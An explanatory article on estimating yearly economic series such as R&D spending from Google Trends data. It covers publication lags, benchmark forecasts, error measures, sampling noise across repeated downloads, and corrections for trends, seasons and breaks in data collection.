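# Estimating yearly economic series month by month from search-engine data: methods, validity and failures

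## Estimating a yearly series before it is published

Governments measure some parts of the economy only once a year, or less often, and publish the results long after the year has ended. Spending on research and development (R&D) is one of them, because they have to survey firms, universities and public laboratories and wait for answers. Search data are available much sooner. Google Trends, a free tool, shows how popular a search has been in a country in each month since 2004. Economists fit statistical models, often neural networks, that link past searches to past official figures, then use them to estimate a yearly total early or to spread it over the months of the year. A *nowcast* is an estimate of a present or recent value that has not yet been published.

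The official R&D total, gross domestic expenditure on R&D, covers all research done in a country, whoever pays for it. National offices follow a shared rulebook, the Frascati Manual, and report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes the totals side by side. In the United States, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) combines separate yearly surveys of businesses, universities, government and nonprofits. EU countries send their figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. According to Eurostat's *Information on data*, provisional figures are due ten months after the year ends and final ones after eighteen, and Eurostat publishes them about a month later.

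Switzerland measures its R&D spending less often, every two years since 2015 and every four years before that, according to *Nowcasting R&D Expenditures* (Aboutorabi, 2024), which trains a neural network on Google searches to estimate the totals of eight countries. Startupticker.ch's *Smaller companies picking up momentum* lists surveys for 2008, 2012, 2015 and 2017, so the actual spacing was a little less regular. Only the federal government's own research, a small part of the total, has been counted yearly since 2021, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office (2025).

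Aboutorabi puts the delay in publishing R&D totals at two to three years, which is longer than the OECD's present calendar implies. The OECD released the 2024 totals on 31 March 2026, fifteen months after the year ended, and OECD (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the first official 2025 figures. The OECD had earlier announced revised estimates for 30 September 2026, but the current release no longer lists that date. For Switzerland, two to three years is if anything an underestimate. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office published the 2023 total of 25.9 billion francs on 26 June 2025, in *Almost CHF 26 billion invested in R&D in Switzerland in 2023* (2025), and the previous survey covered 2021. If the 2025 survey follows the same timetable, its result will be published in June 2027. Just before then, the newest Swiss total will still be for 2023, a year that ended almost three and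 a half years earlier.

Some figures are published sooner. Romania's statistical institute published its 2025 R&D total on 17 November 2026, according to ACTMedia's *Romania spends 0.52% of GDP on research and development in 2025* (2026). The United States also publishes an early estimate. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* gives an estimate of $993 billion for 2024, 78% of which comes from surveys that asked businesses and federal agencies what they expected to spend. Search-based models ought to be compared with this estimate, because surveys of expected spending are a strong alternative to search data.

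### Predicting the present

Researchers were already using web searches to predict unemployment figures in 2005, but the best-known early work is by two Google employees, the economist Hal Varian and the analyst Hyunyoung Choi. Official figures on March car sales appear halfway through April, while the volume of car-related searches in early March is visible almost at once. So Varian and Choi (2009), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, proposed to "lower the bar and just try to predict the present." They found that search data improved estimates of current car sales, home sales, retail sales and travel.

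In slides for a San Francisco Fed talk of the same title, Choi and Varian also proposed a way to check the claim. The forecaster first fits the best model available without search data, which may use only the series' own past values, then adds Google Trends and measures how much the errors shrink on data not used to fit the model. Their claim was therefore that search data improve on a decent existing model. A model that uses only searches does not meet that standard just by fitting well.

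The *search index* is a score from 0 to 100 that reflects a search's share of all searches in a place and period. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 Swiss searches in some month concern patents, and that no other month in the download has a higher share. That month scores 100, and a month with 1 in 1,000 scores 50. If people then make the same number of patent searches but twice as many other searches, the index falls by about half even though interest in patents has not fallen.

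Later researchers extended the method from monthly targets to quarterly GDP, and Aboutorabi applied it to yearly R&D spending. Early estimates are needed more for R&D because the official figures take fifteen months to appear, whereas Spain's statistical office publishes its first GDP estimate about thirty days after the quarter ends (García Carreira, López Fernández and Rodríguez Corrochano, 2026, *A Leading Indicator of Economic Activity*). But a yearly series provides fewer observations for fitting and testing a model. Google Trends starts in January 2004, so by the end of 2023 a forecaster had 240 observations per country for monthly car sales but 20 for R&D spending, and about a third of that for Switzerland.

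The word "nowcast" is now used more loosely. García Carreira and colleagues use it only for estimates made during the period they cover or shortly afterwards. By that standard, an estimate of 2025 spending made in December 2026 is very late, though it would still come almost four months before the OECD's figure.

### Three estimates that are easy to confuse

Aboutorabi's study works in two steps, one that predicts yearly totals and one that produces monthly figures. The result is not a monthly nowcast of research spending, as Aboutorabi notes in a footnote. The study involves three separate products, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to consider what someone interested in Germany could want in December 2026.

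| Product | Example | Official total | Search data to hand | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early yearly estimate | Spending in 2025 | Due March 2027 | All of 2025 | The official total, once published |
| Division of a known total | Spending in each month of 2024 | Published March 2026 | All of 2024 | None |
| Current-year monthly estimate | Spending in October 2026 | Probably 2028 | January to November 2026 | None |

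The early yearly estimate can draw on past totals, economic data such as GDP per person and unemployment, and the search index for earlier years and the elapsed months of the current year. It is the only one of the three estimates that can eventually be checked against a published figure.

*Temporal disaggregation* divides a published yearly total among the months, using a monthly series, the *indicator*, to decide how much belongs to each. The monthly estimates must add up to the total, so their agreement with it is no evidence that they are accurate. For example, NCSES's 2023 total of $937.2 billion could be split into twelve equal months of $78.1 billion or assigned entirely to July, and both splits would add up to the total.

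A model's success in predicting yearly totals supports its monthly split only if the relation between searches and spending across years also holds from month to month. That assumption could easily fail. A country whose interest in patents grows over a decade may well have growing research budgets too, but a burst of patent searches in one May need not mean that laboratories spent more that month. Yearly data cannot test this assumption because they contain no information about months. Aboutorabi compares the study's monthly figures for the United States with those of two other methods and with employment in research services, finds several correlations, and concludes, "Lacking ground truth, we cannot rule out or favor a method."

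A monthly estimate for the current year has both of these weaknesses and adds one, because neither the year's total nor searches in the months ahead are known yet. Suppose it is early July, the model forecasts spending of $1,000 billion for the year, and the search index has been 50 in every month so far. If it stays at 50, June accounts for one twelfth of the year's searches, and its spending is estimated at $83 billion. If it averages 75 from July to December, June's share drops to 50/750 and its estimate to $67 billion, though nothing about June has changed. Tests that divide past years using all twelve months of searches avoid this problem, so a good result in them is little evidence of how well the method would work in July.

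When the official total is missing, Aboutorabi suggests dividing the network's own yearly estimate among the months instead. This would already work for 2025, since all of that year's search data are available. But any error in the yearly estimate carries over to the months. If the estimate is 4% too high, the monthly figures will be 4% too high on average, in addition to any errors in how the total is divided.

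### Measuring the error

A yearly estimate with a small error may still be worthless if a trivial method does as well. A model should therefore be compared with a *benchmark forecast*, a simple rule it must beat to show that it is useful. The usual rule is "same as last year". Another is "same growth as last year", which can be hard to beat. For example, inflation-adjusted R&D spending across the OECD area grew by 2.6% in both 2023 and 2024. Here is how the two rules would have done on NCSES's totals for the United States, in billions of dollars and without adjusting for inflation.

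| Year | Official total | Last year's value | Error | Last year's growth repeated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 716.5 | 665.3 | 51.2 (7.1%) | 733.0 | 16.5 (2.3%) |
| 2021 | 788.7 | 716.5 | 72.2 (9.2%) | 771.6 | 17.1 (2.2%) |
| 2022 | 891.9 | 788.7 | 103.2 (11.6%) | 868.3 | 23.6 (2.6%) |
| 2023 | 937.2 | 891.9 | 45.4 (4.8%) | 1,008.5 | 71.3 (7.6%) |

Two measures boil such a table down to one number per method. For official values $y_t$ and estimates $\hat{y}_t$ over $n$ years, the *root mean squared error* (RMSE) and the *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE) are

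$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}, \qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_t \left|\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|.$$

RMSE is in the units of the series, here billions of dollars, and MAPE is in percent. Using last year's value as the estimate gives an RMSE of 71.7 and a MAPE of 8.2%. Assuming last year's growth repeats lowers these to 39.4 and 3.7%, so a model with a MAPE of 5% would beat the first rule but not the second.

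Squaring gives large misses extra weight, and the 2023 miss alone makes up 82% of the growth rule's squared error. Part of that miss may reflect a change in reporting rather than in research, and no search index could have detected it. In the 2023 survey, some firms stopped reporting expenses that did not meet the definition of R&D, and NCSES warns that this lowered the total and made it less comparable with earlier years.

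RMSE also gives more weight to big countries when a study pools several, as Aboutorabi's does. A 5% error on American research spending is $47 billion, more than Switzerland spends on research in total. A model could miss Swiss spending by half and barely change its RMSE. MAPE gives a 5% error the same weight in every country, and Aboutorabi reports both measures.

### Which years the model has seen

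A model can fit the years used to build it almost perfectly and still be useless on others. An *out-of-sample test* therefore scores it only on observations left out of the fitting, for instance by fitting on fifteen yearly totals and checking the remaining three. This test is necessary but can still be far too easy. Suppose the left-out year is 2021 and the model was fitted on both 2020 and 2022. Averaging those two years gives 804.2 against a true 788.7, an error of only 2.0%, but it requires the 2022 figure, which nobody had in 2021.

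A *pseudo-real-time test* moves through past dates in order and at each one uses only data from earlier periods. Strictly, it should also exclude figures that had not yet been published. On the OECD's present timetable, a forecaster in December 2021 would have had totals only up to 2019, and so could not have used the previous year's total as the forecast. Carrying the 2019 figure of 665.3 forward instead gives an error of 15.7%. The error of a trivial forecast for the same year and series is therefore 2.0%, 9.2% or 15.7%, depending on which data the test allows. Comparing error figures from two studies means little without knowing which kind of test produced each.

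Such a test is called "pseudo" because it still uses today's revised data. The 2019 total as it stood in 2021 may have differed from the one in the current tables, and the search index also changes between downloads. Testing on the data available at the time requires *vintages*, copies of each dataset as it stood on a given date. In *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, Varian advises saving all the data used in an estimate, including official statistics, because governments revise theirs several times.

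### Levels and growth rates

Monthly estimates have no official counterpart, so researchers rely on correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series move together. The result can depend heavily on whether they correlate the levels of the series or their growth rates. For example, if an official series is 100, 110, 115, 127, 133 and an estimate is 100, 104, 115, 119, 131, the correlation of the levels is 0.96, but only because both series rise over time. The official series grows fast when the estimate grows slowly, so the correlation of the growth rates is almost −1.

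R&D spending rises in most years, so two monthly estimates of it can correlate in levels even if their growth rates disagree. Aboutorabi compares the neural network's monthly figures for the United States with those of a classical regression method and finds a correlation of 0.73 in levels but −0.17 in growth rates. Studying how research reacts to a recession or a new tax credit requires accurate growth rates.

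### The order of work

The researcher first downloads the search index several times, because each download is based on a sample of searches, and then corrects for long-run trends, seasonal swings and jumps that appear when Google changes how it gathers the data. The researcher then chooses searches plausibly related to the target, fits a model to the yearly figures and tests it against simple forecasts. If the model passes, the researcher uses a regression or the neural network to divide the yearly totals over months, and compares the result with monthly series that were not used to build it, such as employment in research firms. If people will rely on the estimate, it also needs upkeep, because the index, the official totals and people's search habits keep changing.

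## Downloading the search index and measuring its error

Google Trends usually returns two different series when a researcher requests the same search, country and years on two different days. Most of the difference comes from how Google makes the index, and the researcher can estimate and reduce it before fitting any model.

### From searches to scores

Google uses only a sample of searches, because, as Google explains on its help page, processing all the billions it handles every day would take too long. It removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, converts each month's share of the sample to the 0 to 100 scale and rounds the result to a whole number. If the sample for month $t$ contains $n_t$ searches, of which $k_t$ match the request, the index is

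$$I_t=\text{round}\left(100\times\frac{k_t/n_t}{\max_s\,(k_s/n_s)}\right),$$

where the maximum is the highest share among all the months in the download. Google sets the score to 0 if too few people made the search, and does not disclose the threshold. There is also a score of "<1", which, as Cebrián and Domenech (2022), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, explain, marks a month with enough searches to appear but less than a hundredth of the peak. Software that expects numbers can easily misread it.

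Because every score depends on the peak, a new month can change all the earlier scores. In Varian's example, a search has true values of 1,000 and 2,000, which become scores of 50 and 100. If the next value is 3,000, the three scores are 33, 67 and 100, although searches in the first two months have not changed. A researcher who keeps the old scores and appends the new 100 would record no growth in a month when searches rose by half. Downloading the full period again every time avoids this error.

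Rounding causes the largest percentage errors when the index is low. An index of 4 can stand for anything from 3.5 to 4.5, an error of up to 12.5%, whereas at 50 the error is at most 1%. A search could grow by 22%, from 3.6 to 4.4, and still score 4 in both months. Ordinary months often score this low when a search has one enormous spike, because the index sets the spike to 100 and scales every other month relative to it.

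Google also adds random noise to protect privacy. According to its help page, the noise is always present and most noticeable for rare searches, where a spike may not reflect any real searching. Google added this warning between the April and July 2026 versions of the page. Google has not published the size of the noise or the date it began, so the calculations below leave it out and probably understate the error a little.

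### How large the sampling error is

*Infodemiologists Beware* quotes the guide to a related Google service for health researchers, which describes the data as a uniformly distributed random sample of web searches since 2004, updated once a day. If that is right, and a month's sample should contain 100 matching searches on average, the actual number varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the typical error is 10%. More generally, an expected count of $\lambda$ has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Averaging $m$ independent downloads divides this error by $\sqrt{m}$, and averaging the twelve months of a year divides it by $\sqrt{12}$.

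| Expected matching searches in a month's sample | One month, one download | One month, five downloads | Yearly average, one download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.4% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

These counts are invented, because Google does not disclose how many searches it samples. For any count, though, a monthly figure is about three and a half times as noisy as a yearly one from the same download, and it takes twelve downloads to reduce its error to that of the yearly figure. The change between two months is noisier still. With an expected count of 100 in each month, its error is about 14%, so a real rise of 5% could not be distinguished from noise in one download. A model could therefore estimate yearly totals well from data that are much too noisy to divide those totals among the months.

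The table also leaves out the error in the peak month. The month that scores 100 is often one whose share came out too high by chance. If its share is 10% too high, every other month in that download scores about 9% too low. This doesn't affect comparisons between years within one download, because the error is the same in all of them, but it does affect comparisons between separate downloads or countries.

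In *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, Cebrián and Domenech simulated repeated downloads for an invented search with a seasonal pattern, which appeared 200 times per period in the average sample. They did the same for a rarer search that appeared 20 times. After averaging ten downloads, the common search had a correlation of 0.997 with its true popularity. The rarer one was less accurate even after averaging twenty. The square-root rule predicts this, since ten downloads of the common search contain 2,000 matching searches per period and twenty downloads of the rare one contain only 400. It would take a hundred downloads of the rare search to match ten of the common one.

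### What repeated downloads look like

Repeated downloads of the same moderately popular search can differ widely. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) downloaded "GDP Growth" several times for Brazil and the United States, covering January 2009 to January 2019 each time. The correlations between three of the downloads were 0.50 to 0.56 for Brazil and 0.52 to 0.66 for the United States. Two researchers using different downloads could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether the search predicts anything. When Medeiros and Pires compared averages of seven downloads with averages of seven others, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.95.

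They also tested how differences between downloads affect a forecast. In 2020 they trained a model on pandemic-related searches to estimate new cases of severe respiratory illness in Brazil, once with each of eight downloads and once with their average. The average gave a root mean squared error of 889 cases, compared with 901 for the best single download and 1,341 for the worst. For deaths, one download had a slightly lower error than the average (144 compared with 149), but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be.

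Another of their experiments is less convincing. They built artificial target series from five of twenty searches and tested whether a standard selection method could pick out those five. It was right 51% to 68% of the time with single downloads and 65% to 76% with averages. But they built the target from a single noisy download in the first case and an average in the second, so part of the gain comes from a cleaner target.

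Cebrián and Domenech found closer agreement between downloads, but the differences still affected forecasts. They repeated searches for four Austrian cities, restricted to travel, on six dates in February and March 2021. The later downloads had correlations of 0.79 to 0.94 with the first. They then fitted the same tourism model to each download. For Graz, the highest and lowest one-month-ahead forecasts differed by 2,681 arrivals, about 5% of the city's monthly average, while for Vienna the gap was 0.7%.

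Behnen, Kessler and colleagues ran the most detailed test of different time scales in *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*. For several weeks they repeated requests for three German searches over 16 different periods and measured how much the score for a given date varied between downloads. They expressed this variation as an average standard deviation, in percent of the mean.

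| Search (Germany) | Hourly | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sofa* | 87.4% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| *dachdecker* (roofer) | 33.3% | 12.8% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| *kurzarbeit* (short-time work) | 38.4% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 100.9% |

Monthly data on everyday searches are fairly stable. *Kurzarbeit* is the exception because of the spike problem. Searches for it rose sharply at the start of the pandemic in 2020, which pushed the scores for earlier years down to almost nothing. At that level, a month that scores 0 in half the downloads and 1 in the other half already has a deviation of 100%. Researchers studying a recession would particularly want to use searches like this.

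Behnen and colleagues found that search volume accounted for about half of the variation in such deviations, so Google was only partly right when it told them that the deviations should be marginal and occur only for rare searches. People searched for *sofa* about five times as often as for *dachdecker*, so its deviation should be less than half as large if sampling were the only source of error. In their monthly figures, it is three quarters as large. Rounding and errors in the peak could explain some of the remaining error.

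*Constructing Daily Economic Sentiment Indices Based on Google Trends* (2020), which builds search indices for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that sampling noise can be substantial for small countries and for US states. *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* repeated several searches on ten consecutive days in 2014 and found that the downloads differed more for earlier years than for later ones. Both findings are a problem for estimating Swiss research spending, because Switzerland is small and a model of a yearly series has too few observations to discard the early years.

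### Zeros

A score of 0 usually means that Google withheld the figure, not that nobody searched. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, collected weekly data on flu-related searches in the United States and found that the number of zeros rose by 40% at the start of 2024 and has stayed high since. For "Nasal Congestion" in Alaska, the share of zeros more than doubled between the downloads of February and April 2024. They suspect a change in Google's algorithm.

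Monthly data for a whole country tend to have fewer zeros, but can still have many. For *SignalAudit-QD*, Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) downloaded monthly US data for 20 searches related to AI, and in eight of them at least half the months before 2020 were zeros. Some of these searches may have been almost unknown then, but the index is also zero for searches just below the threshold. The researchers reran their analysis without the eight searches and did not try to guess the missing values.

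Zeros also distort averages. Suppose a search's true score is 10, but it clears the threshold in only three of five downloads and is reported as zero in the other two. The average is then 6, which is 40% too low. More downloads would not fix this, because zeros always pull the average down. The researcher should count the zeros before averaging and either drop the search or combine it with others.

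Google Trends combines search terms joined by a plus sign. A request for "patent attorney + patent lawyer" returns one series for searches that match either phrase, and the combined volume may clear the threshold even if neither phrase does alone. Combining terms also reduces the sampling error. If ten phrases have 20 expected searches each and no search matches more than one phrase, the error is 22% for each phrase and 7% for the group. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Lets You Compare 220% More Search Terms* (2026), users can now put 50 terms in a group and compare eight groups, up from 25 terms and five groups.

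The drawback of grouping searches is that the most popular phrase dominates the result, so a group should contain only searches that mean roughly the same thing. Djorno and colleagues use a computer to group searches whose series move together. This is harder for the rarest searches, which have too few non-zero values to show how they move.

### How many downloads to average

Djorno and colleagues explain that Google stores the result of each request and returns the same numbers until midnight UTC, when it draws a new sample. Collecting five different samples therefore normally takes five days. They consider this impractical for forecasts needed immediately, such as flu forecasts, but someone estimating a total that will come out months later can easily wait two weeks.

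Researchers have chosen very different numbers of downloads. Cebrián and Domenech mention one study that downloaded data for "jobs" 24 times and found correlations of at least 0.99 between the downloads, and another that downloaded data for "Chevrolet" 50 times and found an average standard deviation above 15%. *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths* averaged monthly data downloaded on 15 separate days in March 2025, following the advice of Medeiros and Pires.

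A simple formula gives a better answer than copying another study. If single downloads have a correlation of $r$ with each other and their errors are independent, two averages of $m$ downloads each should have a correlation of

$$r_m=\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

The three Brazilian downloads of "GDP Growth" had an average correlation of 0.535, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.89 between averages of seven. The actual correlation was 0.92, which suggests that the errors were close to independent. To reach 0.95, a researcher would need about 17 downloads of that search, but only about five for Graz, the least consistent of the Austrian searches. A researcher can take three or four downloads, calculate $r$ and decide how many more to collect.

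This rule is less reliable for searches with a strong Christmas peak. The peak appears in every download, so $r$ will be high however noisy the other months are. It is safer to calculate $r$ after removing the seasonal pattern, or on yearly averages if the model uses only those.

Averaging also narrows the range of the index. In Cebrián and Domenech's simulation, the scores of the rare search ran from 18 to 100 in a single download but from 27.1 to 81.3 in the average of twenty, because the highest and lowest scores in any one download are partly due to chance. So a researcher who trains a model on averages needs as many downloads for the newest month as for the rest. Dividing each download by its own mean before averaging stops a peak caused by chance in one download from lowering the scores of all its other months.

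### Joining separate downloads

For a yearly target, the simplest choice is a single monthly download starting in January 2004. Longer daily or weekly series have to be joined from several downloads, because Google chooses the time step according to the length of the period. In tests by Behnen and colleagues, Google returned daily data for periods shorter than about eight months and monthly data for periods longer than five years. A twenty-year daily series therefore takes dozens of downloads, each with its own peak of 100.

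The usual solution is to let neighbouring downloads overlap. If the same weeks average 80 in the earlier download and 40 in the later one, the researcher doubles every score in the later one. But both averages contain errors, so their ratio does too, and that error affects every score after the join. If each average has an error of 4%, the ratio has an error of 5.7%. After nine joins the accumulated error is about 17%, and it looks just like a long-run trend in the finished series.

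Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues (2021), in *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends*, found that daily data fail to capture long-run trends. They download the same search repeatedly as daily, weekly and monthly data, then adjust the daily series to agree with the other two. The long-run movement then comes from the monthly data, which need no joining. Their free software, trendecon, does this, and its function *ts_gtrends_mwd* makes the adjustment with the Chow–Lin method, a regression technique that statistical offices also use to divide yearly totals over shorter periods. Bleher and Dimpfl (2022), in *Knitting Multi-Annual High-Frequency Google Trends to Predict Inflation and Consumption*, used regression to join downloads at any time step from months to minutes, and checked the results against old datasets from Google.

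Comparing different searches raises a similar problem. To find out whether Swiss people search more for patents or for laboratory jobs, a researcher must put both in one request, and if one is far more popular, the other rounds to zero in every month. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) solves this with a method called Google Trends Anchor Bank, or G-TAB. The method first builds a list of searches, called anchors, that range from very popular to very rare. It requests each anchor together with others of similar popularity, which links them all to a single reference search.

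To place a new search on this common scale, G-TAB requests it together with an anchor from the middle of the list. If the new search rounds to nearly zero, the next request uses a less popular anchor. If it is far more popular than the anchor, the next request uses a more popular one. Each step halves the remaining list, so six or seven requests are enough for a hundred anchors. This fixes the scale and most of the rounding error but not the sampling error, so averaging is still needed. G-TAB is unnecessary for a model that uses only each search's own changes over time.

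### Google's official interface

Until 2025, researchers automated their downloads with unofficial packages such as gtrendsR and pytrends. On 24 July 2025 Google (2025) announced an official API, which lets programs request the data directly. It offers daily, weekly, monthly and yearly figures for countries and regions, with data up to two days before the request. The scores keep the same scale from one request to the next instead of being rescaled to a peak of 100, so users can add new months without downloading the old ones again. The scores are still relative and do not give the number of searches.

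The API covers only the last 1,800 days, or about five years, which makes it nearly useless for training a model of a yearly series. In December 2026 the window contains four complete years, 2022 to 2025, and Switzerland has published a research total for only one of them. The API could help keep a long series up to date, since a researcher can use the overlapping months to rescale its figures to match an older download. Google's announcement does not say that the API uses all searches, so repeated requests are probably still worthwhile.

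Few people can use it so far. In August 2026, Google was still taking applications for a test version and giving priority to people who could start quickly and send feedback. Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) had no access, so they used their own program to collect Google's lists of trending searches for *GoogleTrendArchive*. In November, Rafe and colleagues wrote that people still had to apply for access.

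### Can anyone reproduce an old index?

An index that changes with every download raises doubts about published results. Simon van Norden, a finance professor at HEC Montréal, raised this objection to Choi and Varian's best-known work, which used searches about jobs and welfare to predict new claims for unemployment benefits in the United States. In October 2016 he tried to rebuild their index, applied the same filter and got a series essentially uncorrelated with the original. In *Big Data and Fake Forecasts*, he guessed that Google had started to remove slow movements from its data, including the business cycle that the index was supposed to capture.

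Varian replied in 2017 by comparing the data they had saved in 2011 with a new download for "welfare and unemployment", one of the two categories. A regression showed that each series was approximately a stretched and shifted copy of the other. The seasonal pattern and the big jump at the start of the recession matched. Varian attributed the remaining differences to sampling, the conversion of weekly data into months, and the new peak.

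This answers van Norden's guess, at least for the 2017 data, because a filter of that kind would have flattened the jump. But it is a lenient test of reproducibility. Suppose the seasonal swings and the recession give a series a standard deviation of 10 points, and each download adds independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two downloads will then have a correlation of 0.96. If a model uses only what remains after removing those large swings, and the real variation in that remainder has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between downloads falls to 0.2. Varian also chose a broad category in a country with a huge number of searches, where sampling error is small. Narrow searches about research in a small country would be less reproducible.

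But Varian's reply does not explain why van Norden's attempt failed. According to Varian, the filter in the original study was a seasonal adjustment, which leaves the recession in place, so the rebuilt index should at least have shown the recession too. Perhaps van Norden's request used a different setting from the original, or Google changed the data for a time in 2016. To find out, someone would have to compare van Norden's October 2016 download with both of Varian's files.

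Varian could reply only because the 2011 data were still available in an appendix to the study. Google does not let users request earlier versions of the index, so a researcher who has not saved a download cannot recover that version. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether an estimate changed because people searched differently or because Google revised its past figures.

Each saved copy should include the unedited file, the date, and the exact search, category, place and period requested. Rafe and colleagues kept full downloads from 7 April and 25 August 2026 and showed that their main result held with both. But they did not save Google's raw responses or record which version of the download software they used in April, so they cannot tell how much of the difference between the two downloads came from sampling, rescaling or revision.

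## Correcting for trends, seasons and changes in data collection

Averaging many downloads reduces random error but not errors that are the same in every download. The index also moves because total searches grow, people search for different things in August and November, and Google has changed how it collects the data. Researchers usually correct for all three before fitting a model, but with a yearly target, these corrections can remove most of what the model could have learned from.

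### When all other searches grow

Suppose searches for a subject rise from 100 to 120 while all searches rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The subject's share falls from 10% to 8%, so its index falls by 20%, although people searched for it 20% more often.

Many topics have made up a shrinking share of Google searches since 2004. Woloszko (2020), in *Tracking activity in real time with Google Trends*, gives US searches about science as an example. The paper, which introduced the OECD Weekly Tracker to estimate GDP growth in 46 countries from Google searches, explains the decline by a change in Google's users. The early ones were closer to a community of experts, and the general population joined later. Even if every early user searches for science as often as before, its share falls when the newcomers search for it less.

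Umana Dajud (2024), in *Nowcasting the growth rate of the ICT sector*, found a similar decline in Austrian searches about statistics while building a model of yearly growth in information and communication technology. The decline was steepest in the first years, when total searches grew fastest. Because the slope changes over time, neither subtracting a straight line nor using yearly growth rates removes the bias. Searches about patents or research grants are probably among the worst affected, since Google's early users would have been unusually interested in them.

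The bias also differs between countries. *Infodemiologists Beware* reports that in June 2022 Google handled 91% of searches in Switzerland, 70% in South Korea and under 4% in China. Aboutorabi, whose study of eight countries includes all three, says that the changing adoption of Google affects the predictions for every country.

### The OECD's correction

Woloszko's correction relies on the fact that Google divides every search in a country by the same total. If $S_{c,t}$ is the number of searches for subject $c$ in month $t$, $T_t$ is the number of all searches and $K_c$ is the constant that sets the peak to 100, then

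$$\log I_{c,t}=\log S_{c,t}-\log T_t+\log K_c.$$

The middle term is the same for every subject. In the example above, the index changes by −0.22 in logs, which is the subject's own growth of 0.18 minus the growth of all searches, 0.41. The correction estimates the shared term and subtracts it, in four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of every series.
2. Extract a smooth long-run trend from each series with a Hodrick–Prescott filter. For a series $x_t$, the filter chooses the trend $\tau_t$ that minimises $\sum_t(x_t-\tau_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t[(\tau_{t+1}-\tau_t)-(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})]^2$. The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in slope, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother trend.
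3. Apply principal component analysis to these trends. The first component is the weighted combination that accounts for as much of their joint variation as possible.
4. Rescale that component to the mean and standard deviation of the average log series, then subtract it from each log series.

Woloszko also tried a regression with a fifth-degree polynomial in time and got similar results, but preferred the first method because the degree of the polynomial is an arbitrary choice, though the filter's $\lambda$ also has to be chosen.

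The method assumes that any long-run movement shared by all the series comes from the total number of searches. Woloszko argues that the searches are unlikely to share a long-run trend for any other reason, because they cover topics as different as animal products, mental health and rail transport. The example below shows what happens if they do share a trend for another reason. All searches rise by 50%, as before, and a simple average replaces the principal component.

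| Subject | Change in searches | Change in index | Log change in index | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +20% | −20% | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Cars | 0% | −33% | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Travel | +50% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |

The differences between subjects are now correct, with science growing by 0.18 more than cars both in the searches themselves and in the last column. But the correction also removed the average growth of the three subjects, so the corrected series for science falls slightly even though searches for it rose by 20%. If people searched more for all three because they were getting richer, the correction removed that real trend too.

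Removing the common trend does only modest harm to the Weekly Tracker's estimates. The filter assigns only slow movements to the trend, so a recession of a year or two mostly remains in the data, but a depression as long as Greece's after 2008 would partly disappear. The problem is worse for research spending, because Aboutorabi's 57 search subjects were all chosen for their connection to research. Their common trend could be the country's growing or shrinking interest in research, which is the information needed to estimate spending.

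### Does the method of detrending matter?

Umana Dajud compared six ways of removing the trend, each time fitting the same kind of model to data from 2004 to 2017 and then predicting growth in 2018 and 2019. Three of the six use lowess, which draws a smooth curve through a series by fitting small regressions to neighbouring points. Fixed effects remove whatever is common to a country, a month or a year. The errors are RMSEs in percentage points of growth.

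| Treatment of the index | Error, 2004–2017 | Error, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott, then Lowess | 2.53 | 2.58 |
| Hodrick–Prescott | 0.32 | 2.71 |
| Fixed effects | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| Lowess on logs | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| Lowess | 2.55 | 2.92 |
| Hodrick–Prescott on logs | 0.0001 | 3.41 |

The last method fits the earlier years almost perfectly but predicts the later ones worst. The rest of the ranking is weak evidence, because changing only the number of units in a one-layer network made the error on the same two years vary from 2.58 to 3.69, a wider range than in the table. The comparison also has no model trained on the untreated index, so it cannot show whether detrending helped.

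### Seasons

The standard way to remove seasonal swings is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier. If an index is 40 in December 2024 and 44 in December 2025, its log change is $\log 44-\log 40=0.095$, and the usual December dip cancels out. Woloszko does this for Google's categories, which are broad classes of searches such as those about cars, after removing the common trend. Topics, which collect searches on one subject in any language, are less seasonal and often react to specific events, so Woloszko only takes their logarithm. Year-on-year differencing loses the first year of data and combines the sampling errors of two months.

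Yearly averages don't need seasonal correction because each contains every season once, but averages over part of a year do. Suppose a search scores 60 in most months but 30 in June, July and August. Its average is 60 for January to May, 49 for January to August and 52.5 for the full year, though interest was normal for the season throughout. Aboutorabi's model uses such year-to-date averages along with an indicator for each month, so it has to estimate the seasonal pattern from the data. Comparing the first eight months with the same months of the previous year would remove most of the pattern in advance.

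### The breaks of 2011, 2016 and 2022

In January 2011 Google changed how it assigns searches to places, and in January 2016 it changed how it collects data. A third change took effect in January 2022. Djorno and colleagues show that Google marks all three on its charts. Each change can make the index jump even when people's interest has not changed.

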